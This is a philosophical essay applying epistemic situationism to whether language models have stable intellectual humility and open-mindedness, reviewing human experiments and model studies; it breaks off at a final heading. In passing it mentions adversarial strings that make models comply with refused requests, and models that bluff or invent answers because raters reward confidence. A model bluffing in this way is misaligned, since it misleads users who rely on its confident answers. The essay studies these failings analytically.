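# Do language models have stable intellectual virtues? The challenge from epistemic situationism

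## What is an intellectual virtue, and what does it mean for one to be stable?

An intellectual virtue is a lasting excellence in how an agent forms, holds, revises or expresses beliefs. Intellectual humility and open-mindedness are standard examples. Philosophers have written about such traits since antiquity, and since the 1980s a branch of the theory of knowledge called virtue epistemology has focused on them. Epistemic situationists doubt that most people have these virtues, arguing that trivial circumstances sway human thinking too easily. A similar doubt arises about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because their answers can change when a user rephrases a question.

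In a hypothetical case, a user asks a model, "Do you happen to know when the public library in Vale Seco opened?" The model replies that it has no reliable information and suggests writing to the town's archive. Another user types, "Year the Vale Seco public library opened?" and the model answers "1923" without expressing any doubt, though it is equally ignorant of the date both times. Someone who saw only the first exchange would call the model humble, but someone who saw both might say that it has no humility, or that it has some and the curt wording suppressed it. The difference could also be chance, since a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. Choosing between these explanations requires a definition of humility and a standard for how consistently a model must show it.

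### Humility and open-mindedness

Intellectual virtues differ from moral ones in their aim. Baehr (2023) traces intellectual virtues to a desire for truth, knowledge or understanding, whereas moral virtues serve ends such as justice and the relief of suffering. The difference matters because much of the evidence on language models concerns moral judgement, and a model whose moral verdicts are inconsistent may still be quite consistent in admitting what it does not know.

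Most definitions of intellectual humility include an awareness that one can be wrong. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Intellectual Humility* records disagreement about nearly everything else. In an influential proposal, Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015) argue in *Intellectual Humility* that a humble person is suitably attentive to their intellectual limitations and "owns" them. These limitations include gaps in knowledge, mistakes, poor memory and missing skills. Owning a limitation means believing that one has it, admitting it when appropriate, caring about its effects and doing something about it where possible. Their example is Mary, a well-read woman who, when someone mentions a book as though everybody had read it, says that she does not know it.

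Whitcomb and colleagues reached this view partly by criticising its rivals. One rival equates humility with having correct beliefs about how well supported one's beliefs are. Their counterexample is a man who rightly thinks his opinions on current affairs are worthless but keeps making pronouncements. Similarly, a language model's internal states could accurately represent its uncertainty about a date while its output stated the date confidently. Another rival equates humility with underrating oneself, but they argue that a person can judge their own strengths accurately and still be very humble. They also consider too much attention to one's limits a fault, which they call servility. A chatbot would not be humbler for hedging when asked for the capital of France. For the study of models, it is enough to treat humility as recognising the limits of what one knows and acting on them. This leaves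 out regret, which is much harder to look for in a machine than an admission of ignorance.

Open-mindedness is a willingness to consider opposing views and to change one's mind when the reasons warrant it. Baehr, in a definition reproduced in Philosophy News' *What is Open-mindedness*, describes it as being willing and, within limits, able to leave one's default standpoint to take another seriously. Peters, Turner and Battaly (2025), in *Intellectual Humility Without Open-Mindedness*, argue that serious engagement is not sufficient. A conspiracy theorist may listen carefully, restate an opponent's case correctly and offer relevant counter-evidence, all with no intention of changing her mind. Open-mindedness therefore also requires a willingness to revise one's beliefs because of that engagement. A person can also be too willing to change her mind. Carter and Gordon, in *Openmindedness and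 Truth*, discuss Robert Roberts and Jay Wood's case of a student who adopts each philosophy on the syllabus in turn and drops it the following week. Roberts and Wood call this intellectual flaccidity. A model that abandons a correct answer as soon as a user objects looks more like this student than like an open-minded inquirer.

Humility and open-mindedness often go together, but Peters and colleagues show that a person can have one without the other. Humility concerns one's own limitations, so a scientist working entirely alone can have it, whereas open-mindedness requires engaging with what other people think. A person can also acknowledge the gaps in their knowledge while declining to reopen a question they know the answer to, such as whether an extremist doctrine is false. An experiment on one trait is therefore weak evidence about the other.

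### Character or reliability

Philosophers disagree about what makes such a trait a virtue, and reliabilists judge it by its results. Ernest Sosa, who introduced the notion into the current debate in 1980, defines an intellectual virtue relative to an environment. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, his definition is that a person has the virtue if something in their inner nature would mostly lead them to truth and away from error, within a certain field of propositions and under certain conditions. John Greco's similar definition covers both innate faculties, such as good eyesight, and acquired habits, such as a birdwatcher's skill at telling species apart. Battaly (2018), in *Intellectual virtue*, points out that reliabilists can also count open-mindedness as a virtue, as long as it is stable and reliably produces true beliefs.

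For responsibilists, a virtue is a character trait. Linda Zagzebski calls it a deep and enduring acquired excellence with two components, motivation and success. An open-minded person wants the truth, so she tries to consider other people's views on their merits, and she reliably manages to do so. Baehr emphasizes motivation. According to a review of his 2011 book *The Inquiring Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the virtuous thinker has a positive attitude to intellectual goods that amounts to a kind of love, and mere talents and faculties do not count as virtues.

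James Montmarquet, another responsibilist, argues for separating virtue from results. If people learned that a demon had arranged the world so that careful, fair-minded inquiry led to error, they would not conclude that Galileo had been intellectually vicious. Zagzebski (2000), also a responsibilist, insists in *Responses*, however, that nobody would count open-mindedness or carefulness as virtues without thinking that they lead to truth. Yet the benefits of open-mindedness depend on circumstances. Carter and Gordon observe that a person whose beliefs about physics are mostly true may keep more true beliefs by being dogmatic.

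*Virtuous Distinctions* argues that there should be no conflict between the two camps. For a language model, though, the choice between them affects what an experiment can establish. A researcher can count how often a model's answers are true, or how often it admits ignorance when it is ignorant, but cannot establish from such counts that it loves truth. Zagzebski remarks that "machine-like reliability" is not enough for knowledge, but the example is a human savant who can say nothing about how the answers come, and the theory is explicitly one of human knowledge. Zagzebski allows that other intelligent species might have different virtues.

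Researchers can study whether a trait is stable without first settling what motivates it. Whitcomb and colleagues distinguish the trait of humility from the virtue. A person can have the trait for many reasons, but it becomes an intellectual virtue only when a strong concern for truth and knowledge motivates it. If a model lacked even the trait, researchers would not need to ask about its motives.

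### What goes into a model's answer

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn input text into output text. Developers set the weights in training. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further, using example answers and ratings of the model's own answers, so that it responds in a helpful, conversational manner. Much of a model's habit of admitting ignorance, or of guessing, comes from this stage. The default assistant is the resulting character, which users meet unless someone has asked for a different one.

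In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed while its context, all the text available to it when it answers, varies. The context usually begins with a system prompt, in which the company running the service gives standing instructions ("You are a travel agent's assistant; keep replies short"). It also includes the user prompt, which is what the person types, earlier turns of the conversation, and any documents the model has retrieved. Instructions in the context can give the model a persona, a character to speak as, such as a brusque professor. It is a further question whether the weights, the default assistant or the persona would have the virtue.

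Chance enters as the model writes. At each step it computes a score z for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the program converts the scores into probabilities. The usual formula for token i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over all tokens and T, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A low temperature concentrates the draw on the highest-scoring tokens, and a higher one spreads it out. In the library case, the opening of "I don't know" and the opening of "1923" may both have a fair probability, and a single draw then decides which answer the user reads. Prompt sensitivity is something else: a change in the probabilities themselves when the text of the prompt changes and its meaning does not. One answer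 to each wording cannot separate the two.

### A test for having a trait

The most widely used standard comes from the philosopher John Doris (2002), in *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of the book *Lack of Character*. Doris starts with the claim that a person who has a trait will behave accordingly in conditions that call for it. Under this claim, a single lapse would be enough to show that the person lacks the trait, so Doris makes it probabilistic. A probability barely above chance would not support a confident attribution, so Doris further requires that the person act in keeping with the trait "with markedly above chance probability". If C is a condition that calls for the trait and B is the fitting behaviour, P(B | C) must be well above chance. Doris had moral traits in mind, especially compassion, but the formula is not limited to them.

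For humility, C might be a question the model can't answer, and B admitting that it doesn't know. Chance is harder to define, but a sensible baseline is how often the model says it doesn't know across all questions. If a model says "I'm not sure" to 60 per cent of all questions, it shows no humility by saying so to 60 per cent of the ones it can't answer.

Doris adds a condition about which situations count as evidence of a trait. If nearly everyone at a party is talkative, talking there does not show that a guest is an extravert. Doris calls a situation diagnostic when it is unfavourable enough to the behaviour that the person's disposition explains it better than the setting does. For a model, the curt request for a year is a harder test of admitting ignorance than a conversation in which the system prompt has told it to do so whenever in doubt.

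Doris concedes that "markedly above chance" is imprecise and expects the threshold to vary from trait to trait. Mark Alfano, the philosopher who extended the situationist argument to intellectual virtues, sets a very high threshold for some of them. He holds that someone who is thorough in 80 per cent of inquiries is not a thorough person, and he puts open-mindedness in the same class. Carter and Gordon see no good reason to demand near-perfect consistency. They borrow an example from John Turri, who points out that Ted Williams, arguably the best hitter in baseball, had a lifetime batting average of .344. The example shows that what counts as reliable depends on the task, but it doesn't give us a figure for open-mindedness. A model that admits its ignorance in 80 per cent of the cases where it doesn't know a date could have the trait and still give its users many invented dates.

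The test for an intellectual virtue is how a person or model behaves. Doris cites a finding that people's descriptions of themselves often have little or no correlation with their behavior, and concludes that questionnaires alone are not enough to show that someone has a trait. The same caution applies when researchers give personality questionnaires to models, because a model may rate itself as very open to correction and then ignore a correction.

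### Kinds of stability

Doris distinguishes a trait's stability from its consistency. Stability is reliable behaviour in repeated, similar situations, and consistency is reliable behaviour across different situations, including some that make the behaviour difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) illustrates both with temperance. A temperate person eats moderately at restaurants month after month, and is also moderate at home, at airports, alone, with friends, and when drinking.

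For people, repeating a trial takes time, so Doris's notion of stability covers both repetition and duration. With language models, the two can be measured separately. A researcher can give a model the same prompt a thousand times in a few minutes, each time in a new conversation with no memory of the others. Steadiness over these repeated trials depends only on how much random sampling changes the answer. Steadiness over time is whether the model behaves next month as it does today. Fixed weights don't change with time, but the developer may retrain the model or rewrite its system prompt while keeping the product's name. Steadiness across situations is whether the model behaves the same way when the context changes, such as the wording, topic, persona or stage of a conversation.

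A model can be steady when one prompt is repeated but unsteady when the wording changes. Suppose a researcher puts each wording of the library question to the model a hundred times, and it admits ignorance 97 times under the polite wording and 4 times under the curt one. Its overall rate is about 50 per cent, the same as if it chose at random with equal odds, yet its behaviour is far more predictable than that once the wording is known. Repeating only one of the wordings, however often, cannot reveal that the model's answers depend on the wording.

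### Robust and local traits

A robust trait, or global trait, shows itself across the varied conditions that call for it. Virtues in the Aristotelian tradition are robust traits, and situationists deny that most people have such traits. Doris accepts that people have steady but narrower dispositions, called local traits, which may be extremely fine-grained. A person might always help in one situation and never in a very similar one. Webber's example is "office-party-temperance", which is compatible with drinking too much at family gatherings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* gives an intellectual example, open-mindedness towards friends while in a good mood. The invented model's humility when someone asks politely is also a local trait.

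It is unclear how narrow a local trait may be, and the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Doris's *Lack of Character* objects that the book never specifies this. A man who is honest at work but not at home might turn out to be honest only about financial disclosure. With models, a trait can be as narrow as a high probability of one sort of reply to one exact prompt, and almost any model has countless "traits" of that kind. Zagzebski prefers to define virtues broadly and to let evidence settle how broadly. In the library case, that means varying the wording, then the topic, then the persona, to find out how much can change before the model stops admitting ignorance and answers "1923".

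## Why do some philosophers think that people lack stable intellectual virtues?

Doubts about intellectual virtue grew out of an older dispute about moral character. Social psychologists had developed a view called situationism. *Epistemic Situationism* (Doris and Amaya 2018), a review of a collection with that title, summarises it as the claim that behaviour and thinking depend less on dispositions, and more on situations, than one might expect. In the late 1990s Doris and Gilbert Harman used this view to argue against virtue ethics, the approach to morality that centres on character. Virtue ethicists use traits such as compassion to explain what people do as well as to praise it, so they have a problem if hardly anyone has these traits.

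Much of the early evidence concerned helping. John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) sent theology students to give a short talk in another building, and their route led past a man slumped in a doorway. Ten per cent of the students who believed they were late stopped to help, compared with 63 per cent of those with time to spare. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of Alfano's work draws the usual lesson that haste predicts whether someone helps better than character does. But a student who hurries past a sick man may still reason carefully, so philosophers who wanted to extend the argument to intellectual virtues needed other experiments.

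Alfano (2012), in *Expanding the situationist challenge to responsibilist virtue epistemology*, extended the situationist argument to traits of intellectual character such as open-mindedness. Olin and Doris (2014), in *Vicious minds*, extended it to the reliability of human thinking in general, which they found to vary unsettlingly with the situation. According to Doris and Amaya, the sceptics even doubted perception and memory. Alfano himself sees little reason to distrust perception in normal conditions, and directs his challenge at character and inference.

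### Two sets of claims that cannot all be true

Alfano's case against responsibilism consists of three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true. Alfano, in *Epistemic Situationism*, an essay of 2017 from the collection that Doris and Amaya reviewed, gives them roughly as follows:

- Almost everyone knows quite a lot.
- Knowledge is true belief that a person gains and keeps through intellectual virtue.
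- Most people's intellectual dispositions are not virtues, because trivial circumstances affect them too much.

If the second and third claims are true, most people have no virtue through which to gain knowledge, so they know little or nothing. This contradicts the first claim because that claim is about "almost everyone". In 2012 Alfano wrote instead that "many" people know quite a bit, which could be true even if most people knew nothing.

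Anyone who accepts two of the claims has to reject the other, and each choice has a drawback. Rejecting the first means becoming a sceptic and holding that most people do not know where they live or what they had for breakfast. Alfano calls the first claim a Moorean platitude, after G. E. Moore, who thought that everyday certainties such as having two hands outweigh any philosophical argument against them. Rejecting the second means giving up the responsibilist theory of knowledge, although someone who did so could still value open-mindedness as a trait that improves inquiry. Rejecting the third means disputing the psychological evidence for it.

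Only the third claim concerns whether people have stable intellectual virtues. A philosopher who thinks that knowledge has nothing to do with virtue avoids the contradiction, but still has to deal with the evidence that people lack virtues.

Alfano (2014) makes a parallel argument against reliabilists, who do not require a love of truth for intellectual virtue. The argument appears in *Expanding the situationist challenge to reliabilism about inference*, a chapter of Fairweather's (2014) collection *Virtue Epistemology Naturalized*. Reliabilists hold that inferential knowledge is true belief that comes from a reliable inferential virtue. Most people know a good deal by inference, the argument goes, but they reach most of their inferential beliefs through heuristics rather than virtues. Heuristics are mental short cuts, such as judging how common something is by how easily examples come to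 mind.

Axtell (2017), in *Thinking Twice about Virtue and Vice*, objects that using the words "rather than" assumes what Alfano has to prove. If some heuristics are virtues, the three claims no longer conflict. Alfano therefore needs a further premise, that heuristics are not reliable enough to count as virtues, and most of the chapter defends it.

Giving up the first claim is less drastic here than in the argument about character, because people could still know what they see and remember. They would lack only the knowledge they think they have reached by reasoning. In 2014 Alfano ruled out even this limited scepticism, citing a survey in which 81.6 per cent of philosophers rejected scepticism. By 2017 he recommended withdrawing many claims to inferential knowledge. To give up the second claim, reliabilists would need a separate theory of inferential knowledge or a much lower standard of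 reliability. To give up the third, they would have to show that people's short cuts usually lead to the truth.

### Conformity, mood and mental short cuts

The best-known evidence on character comes from Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s. People in a group took turns saying aloud which of three lines matched another line in length. All but one were working for Asch, and on certain trials they all gave the same wrong answer. Franzen and Mader report in *The power of social influence* (2023) that Asch's 123 real subjects answered wrongly in 36.8 per cent of those trials. Asch also found that one ally who gave the right answer cut the errors to about a quarter of their usual rate. Alfano infers that most people lack intellectual courage as such and instead have courage when the opposition is not unanimous.

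How much these errors count against a person's character depends on why the person made them. Some of Asch's subjects may have believed their eyes but given the group's answer to avoid standing out. That would be a different failing from believing the group, but still an intellectual one, since the intellectual virtues include how people express beliefs. Other subjects may have reasoned that half a dozen people with normal eyesight were unlikely to all be wrong. The group's answer would then be a relevant influence, and deferring to it might even look like humility. The average also hides large differences between people. About a quarter of the subjects never went along with the group.

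As evidence about mood, situationists cite an experiment by Alice Isen, Kimberly Daubman and Gary Nowicki (1987), who gave people a candle, some matches and a box of drawing pins and asked them to fix the candle to the wall so that it would burn without dripping wax on the floor. The solution is to empty the box, pin it to the wall and stand the candle on it. Among people who had just watched a few minutes of comedy, 75 per cent solved the problem, compared with 20 per cent of those who had watched a neutral film. A comedy gives nobody a reason to think differently about a box, so this is a clearer case of a trivial influence than Asch's experiment. However, the candle problem tests ingenuity, and an ingenious person could still be unwilling to listen to a political opponent, so the result doesn't by itself support Alfano's example of open-mindedness in a good mood.

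The evidence on inference comes mainly from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose studies Alfano recounts in his chapter in Fairweather's collection. In one study, they asked people how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they expected in four pages of a novel, and the typical answer was 13 or 14. For seven-letter words with "n" as the second-to-last letter, it was 4 or 5. Every word in the first group also belongs to the second, so the second group cannot be smaller. Words ending in "ing" come to mind more easily, and people apparently took this to mean that there were more of them.

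In another study, people read about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and bright, studied philosophy, and as a student worried about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. They then ranked eight statements about her by probability. One was that she is a bank teller (B), and another that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement (B and F). The laws of probability require that

P(B and F) ≤ P(B),

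because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet 89 per cent of people without statistical training ranked the conjunction higher, and so did 85 per cent of those with it. They seem to have judged probability by how well each statement fitted the description.

Tversky and Kahneman tried to eliminate the error. When they cut the list to the two statements, 85 per cent of participants still got the order wrong. When they presented a correct argument alongside an argument from resemblance, 65 per cent preferred the argument from resemblance. When they offered 10 dollars for a winning bet, which removed any doubt about what "probable" meant, 56 per cent bet on the conjunction.

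Expertise did not help much either. When doctors considered a woman with blood clots in her lungs, they ranked, on average, having both shortness of breath and partial paralysis as more likely than having partial paralysis alone. Across five such cases, 73 to 100 per cent of the doctors made this error, although they quickly corrected themselves once somebody pointed it out.

A betting experiment used a die with four green faces and two red ones. Students chose a sequence and would win 25 dollars if it turned up in 20 rolls. Sixty-five per cent preferred GRGRRR to RGRRR, presumably because its share of greens is closer to the die's. But GRGRRR contains RGRRR, so it can't turn up unless RGRRR does too. Starting from any given roll, RGRRR has a probability of (2/3)(1/3)⁴, or about 0.8 per cent, and adding a green at the front multiplies that by 2/3.

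Alfano classes all this as situationist evidence, but it bears on stability differently from the work on conformity and mood. Asch and Isen found that behaviour changed with the situation, whereas Tversky and Kahneman found that people relied on resemblance whether they saw two statements or eight, whether they were laymen or doctors, and often even when money was at stake. That looks like a fairly stable disposition. Alfano objects that it is not a good one, and that many people endorse it even when they see the alternative.

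It is harder to say whether this is bad enough to rule out knowledge, because Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to separate resemblance from probability. In ordinary life the two often go together, and Alfano grants that heuristics can be surprisingly accurate. Suppose that problems like Linda's make up 2 per cent of someone's inferences, and that she gets 85 per cent of those wrong and all the rest right. She would be right 98.3 per cent of the time. According to Alfano, reliabilists often discuss thresholds above 90 per cent, and Alvin Goldman has considered 99. She would meet a threshold of 90 per cent but not one of 99.

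Axtell similarly argues that Alfano generalises from too narrow a set of studies and that quick, intuitive thinking can be highly reliable when it suits the problem. Alfano replies that this helps only if people stop using a short cut where it misleads them, and the doctors did not stop until somebody corrected them. Neither side has measured how often ordinary inferences resemble those in the laboratory.

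### Broad virtues and narrow ones

Someone who accepts the experimental results can still say that people have more modest virtues. Olin and Doris reply that this defence trades empirical adequacy, or fit with how people actually think, against normative adequacy, or fit with what makes a virtue worth having. Unqualified open-mindedness is admirable, but situationists read the evidence as showing that few people have it. Open-mindedness when in a good mood may be common, but it is hard to admire, and Alfano compares such traits to being loyal to one's male friends.

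A narrow trait can fall short of being an intellectual virtue even when it produces true beliefs. Imagine a juror who weighs both sides fairly when the courtroom is cool but stops listening to the defence when it is hot. On a cool day she may reach the right verdict for good reasons, but she would have ignored those reasons on a hot day, and she doesn't know this about herself. Doris and Amaya ask whether people can take credit for successes that depended on circumstances they neither chose nor knew they needed.

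Alfano finds the opposite trade-off with heuristics. Broad dispositions, such as judging by resemblance, are common but too unreliable to be virtues. A narrow disposition could be reliable, such as judging frequency by ease of recall only after seeing a large, unbiased sample, but the experiments suggest that people do not restrict themselves in this way.

One response is to keep the broad virtues and accept that few people have them. This position is familiar in ethics, since an ideal can be worth pursuing even if hardly anyone attains it. But for a responsibilist who defines knowledge in terms of virtue, it implies that knowledge is rare too. Heidi Grasswick, whose feminist version of responsibilism Doris and Amaya discuss, avoids this implication. She treats virtues as rare correctives to distortions, such as those that power relations cause, and holds that ordinary knowledge does not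 depend on them.

Dividing traits into broad and narrow may also be too crude. Doris and Amaya, though sympathetic to situationism, allow that a person might be trustworthy only on one subject and within one community. They object when her trustworthiness depends on her mood, or on whether somebody has just praised her for unrelated advice. A physicist who is open-minded about physics in every mood has a narrower trait than general open-mindedness, but it doesn't depend on trivial circumstances. Sosa and others defend limited virtues of roughly this kind. How limited a virtue can be is a separate question.

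### Virtuous acts without virtuous people

Nathan King, Christian Miller and John Turri found a gap in Alfano's 2012 argument. Zagzebski, its main responsibilist target, defines knowledge as true belief that arises from acts of intellectual virtue. On her account, a person can perform such an act without having the virtue, by doing what an intellectually virtuous person would do from the same motive. Someone who is usually dogmatic could therefore gain knowledge on the one occasion when she hears an opponent out because she wants the truth. If so, most people could lack the virtues and still know a great deal.

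Alfano admits that the original argument left out a step, but he makes two replies. First, Zagzebski's requirement is unusually weak, whereas Sosa and Greco require the virtue itself. The argument therefore still applies to other theories, but not to Zagzebski's. Second, he asks where all the virtuous acts come from if most people lack the virtues. People who are open-minded only in a good mood need some other source of open-minded acts when they are in a neutral or bad one.

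A defender could answer that people are generally in a good mood when they form beliefs. Alfano doubts this, and thinks that even if it were true, it would leave too much to luck. He adds that no single mood suits all thinking, citing research that links good moods to exploring ideas, and bad moods to testing them and to more accurate memories. The defender could instead say that people routinely do what a virtuous person would do, for the same reasons, whatever their mood. Alfano regards this as claiming that people have the virtues after all, and so as rejecting situationism rather than accommodating it.

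Alfano draws this conclusion too quickly, because a person can perform an act often without performing it often enough to have the trait. Asch's subjects gave the right answer in about 63 per cent of the trials in which everyone else was wrong. Alfano considers 80 per cent too low for thoroughness, so by the same standard 63 per cent is too low for courage. But the subjects still gave many correct answers under pressure, and a disposition that works more often than not can explain them without any hidden virtue. Their motives are unknown, however, and Zagzebski's definition requires a virtuous motive.

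The reply from virtuous acts therefore weakens the sceptical conclusion that most people know little. It does not show that most people have intellectual virtues, since King, Miller and Turri can make it while granting that most people lack them.

### How well the experiments have held up

Situationists base their view on decades of published psychology, and in the 2010s much of it turned out to be unreliable. According to Alfano, teams that repeated experiments from prominent journals reproduced fewer than half of the effects, and those they did reproduce were much smaller. In 2017 he reassessed the evidence for epistemic situationism. Heuristics and social effects such as Asch's seemed robust, though the social effects were weaker than first reported. Mood effects were harder to reproduce. Attempts to replicate embodied cognition, the idea that bodily sensations and movements shape abstract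 thought, almost always failed. He concluded that the challenge to reliabilism about inference still stood, but that it might be prudent to suspend judgement about both responsibilism and the situationist challenge to it.

Later work on conformity supports his assessment of the social effects. Franzen and Mader recruited 210 people on the University of Bern campus and analysed data from 202. Each participant judged the lengths of lines in ten problems alongside five confederates, who agreed on a wrong answer in six of them. Almost nobody made a mistake when the group was right, but participants followed it 33 per cent of the time when it was wrong, with rates ranging from 10 to 47 per cent across trials. In a second condition, participants earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and the error rate fell to 25 per cent. Even this small reward seems to have reduced conformity, though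 most of it remained.

*Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in the replication catalogue of FORRT, a network for reproducible research, lists this experiment as a successful replication. It also lists a 2019 experiment from Bosnia and Herzegovina as successful, in which participants followed the majority in 35.4 per cent of critical trials. Both experiments' figures are close to Asch's. An earlier review by Rod Bond and Peter Smith, which Franzen and Mader cite, gives a lower average of 25 per cent across 44 close replications.

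Franzen and Mader also asked five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics, which bear more directly on open-mindedness than judging lines does. When the confederates all said that trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of participants agreed, compared with 29 per cent when the confederates all said no. The average difference over the five questions was 38 percentage points. The confederates gave no arguments, and the opinions of five strangers are weak evidence about trade unions, so a person who changed her mind because of them would be too easily swayed. But participants answered only once, aloud and in front of others, and we don't know what they believed afterwards.

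Findings on embodied cognition have continued to replicate poorly. FORRT's *The Influence of Approach and Avoidance Motor Actions on Creative Cognition* records a failed 2025 replication of a study in which arm movements had appeared to affect creativity. Situationists lose a striking example of a trivial influence on thinking, but their argument does not depend on it.

The evidence that mood affects creativity is stronger than Alfano's assessment would suggest. *Happy creativity* (Ritter and Ferguson 2017) reported that happy music helped people with divergent thinking, which means producing many different ideas. *Effects of positive affect and humor on divergent thinking* (Lee, Kenworthy and Paulus 2022) also found that a good mood could improve creative performance compared with a neutral mood. Alfano's advice to suspend judgement about mood's effect on open-mindedness is still reasonable,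 because producing more ideas is different from taking an opponent's idea seriously.

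## What changes when the argument is applied to a language model?

Alfano and other situationists aimed their argument at human beings, and nobody seems to have published a complete version for the intellectual virtues of language models. The nearest work concerns moral judgement. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) drew on the situationists' idea and found that models often change their answers to a moral question when shown emotional passages or pictures that have no bearing on it. But they take no side in the philosophical dispute. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction that combines Doris's test for a trait with Alfano's challenge to the virtues.

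### The argument in premises

For humility, the argument runs as follows:

1. An intellectual virtue is a robust trait.
2. A model has humility as a robust trait only if, across the varied conditions that call for it, the model is markedly more likely than chance to admit the limits of what it knows.
3. Trivial influences, such as curt wording, make these admissions so much rarer that in many of those conditions the model falls short of that standard.
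4. Therefore the model lacks the virtue of humility.

A parallel argument can be made about open-mindedness.

The third premise requires more than sensitivity to prompts. If a model admitted ignorance 97 times in 100 under a polite wording and 91 times under a curt one, the wording would matter, but the model would still pass. In the invented library case, the figures were 97 and 4, so the model would fail. The premise also concerns one model at a time. Alfano's conclusion is about most people, whereas a researcher can test each model separately and may reach different verdicts on different models.

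The second premise counts only conditions that really call for humility. Piovarchy (2023), in *Situationism and trait-eliciting situations*, argues that stress, ambiguity and unfamiliarity can temporarily impair people's capacity to recognise and act on moral reasons, so that a failure under those conditions need not show that they lack the trait. Something similar can happen to a model. Researchers have used automated searches to find near-gibberish strings that make models comply with requests they normally refuse. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare this to making a character in a story behave differently by getting the author drunk. If such a string made a model invent dates, that would be weak evidence about its humility. This reason for discounting the failure doesn't apply if the model invents dates in response to a short, clear question about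 a library.

A single exchange is not enough to tell whether a model lacks a capacity or a trait. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) reports that a commercial model gave the time in Tokyo to the minute, then apologised when the user pointed out that it had no real-time access. DeVilling concludes that honesty required prompting. But the user had already stated the limit, and the model may only have been agreeing. A better test would be to ask the same model, in a new conversation, whether it can see a clock. If it says no, it can recognise the limit, and its first answer about Tokyo looks more like a failure of humility than a missing capacity.

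### Reliance instead of knowledge

Alfano's argument threatens to lead to scepticism because it conflicts with the platitude that almost everyone knows a lot. There is no such platitude about language models. DeVilling denies that they know things in the way people do, and assesses their statements only as claims to knowledge. Someone who agrees with DeVilling can accept that models have no intellectual virtues without giving up any belief about who knows what.

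The sceptical threat returns for anyone who credits models with knowledge and defines knowledge by virtue. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) adapts philosophers' definitions of knowledge to language models, including one based on Zagzebski's work. Under this definition, a model knows a claim if the claim is true, the model believes it, and only truthfulness motivates the belief. A model without motives would then know nothing, however often it was right. But this conclusion is easier to accept than scepticism about people, and many readers would choose another definition.

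In practice, the question is when people may rely on a model. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a thesis on AI systems as sources of testimony, compares this to choosing which human experts to trust. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) lists intellectual humility and a willingness to revise beliefs among the behaviours such systems should show, and describes current models' honesty and truthfulness as still somewhat limited and brittle. A premise about reliance can therefore replace the one about knowledge: users may rely on a model's confident answers without checking them only if the model would have admitted it if it hadn't known.

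Suppose that users ask a model 1,000 questions, and that it answers 900 correctly but lacks the information to answer the other 100. If everyone uses the polite wording, it admits ignorance 97 times and invents 3 answers, so 3 of its 903 confident answers are false, or about 0.3 per cent. If everyone uses the curt wording, it invents 96 answers, so 96 of 996 are false, or about 9.6 per cent. The model has the same information in both cases, but a confident answer is about thirty times as likely to be false under the curt wording, a difference that few users would suspect.

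But the premise is too strict as stated. A printed railway timetable doesn't flag which entries may be wrong, yet people reasonably rely on it because it is nearly always right. If the model lacked the answer to only one question in 1,000, even the curt users would rarely get a false answer. Humility matters for reliance mainly when people ask questions the model can't answer correctly, which are more likely to be about an obscure town's library than the capital of France.

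### One subject and thousands of trials

Many of the human experiments compare different people. In Darley and Batson's study, 10 per cent of hurried students and 63 per cent of the rest stopped for the slumped man, but each student passed him only once, so we can't tell what any one of them would have done at a different pace. Perhaps haste made no difference to nearly half of the students, because 10 per cent would have stopped in either case and 37 per cent in neither, while the other 53 per cent would have stopped only with time to spare. Or perhaps haste affected every student, cutting each one's chance of stopping from 63 per cent to 10. Tully (2014) notes in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics* that critics of situationism call for repeated trials because a single performance, they object, proves little about a trait.

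With a model, researchers can run those trials, giving the same weights both wordings thousands of times without one run affecting the next. A theology student would remember the man in the doorway. If a model admits ignorance with probability p, the standard error of an estimate from n independent runs is

√(p(1 − p) / n),

which for p = 0.5 and n = 1,000 is about 1.6 percentage points. So researchers can measure how much a change of wording alters an individual model's behaviour, whereas Darley and Batson could measure only a difference between groups.

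However, a thousand runs of one model are all observations of a single subject, so they don't show how other models behave. If every run uses the library question, they also don't show how the same model handles medicine or law. To test for a robust trait, a researcher would learn more from running a hundred different questions ten times each than from running one question a thousand times.

Direct comparisons of people and models are hard to interpret. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, gave personality questionnaires to both more than once. The models' scores varied significantly more, and rewording the items also made their answers inconsistent. But people may look steadier than they are because they can remember their previous answers, whereas a model that starts afresh cannot. The results also concern self-description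 rather than intellectual conduct. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren’t Human*, conclude that models' responses to personality tests fully meet none of six defining characteristics of personality. If so, the scores may not measure the same thing in models as in people.

Another difference is that developers train models to follow instructions and adopt roles on request, whereas nobody had trained Asch's subjects to agree with strangers. When a model hedges less because its system prompt requires short replies, it may be doing what its developers trained it to do. Similarly, a quiz contestant told to answer in one word will stop hedging, but that does not show she has lost her humility.

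Training can also produce a failing that has little to do with the situation. According to DeVilling, people who rate models' answers tend to prefer confident, complete ones to admissions of ignorance, so a model trained on their ratings learns to bluff. A model that bluffed however a question was worded would lack humility, but its behavior would be stable, so the situationist argument would not be needed to show the flaw.

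### What would have the trait?

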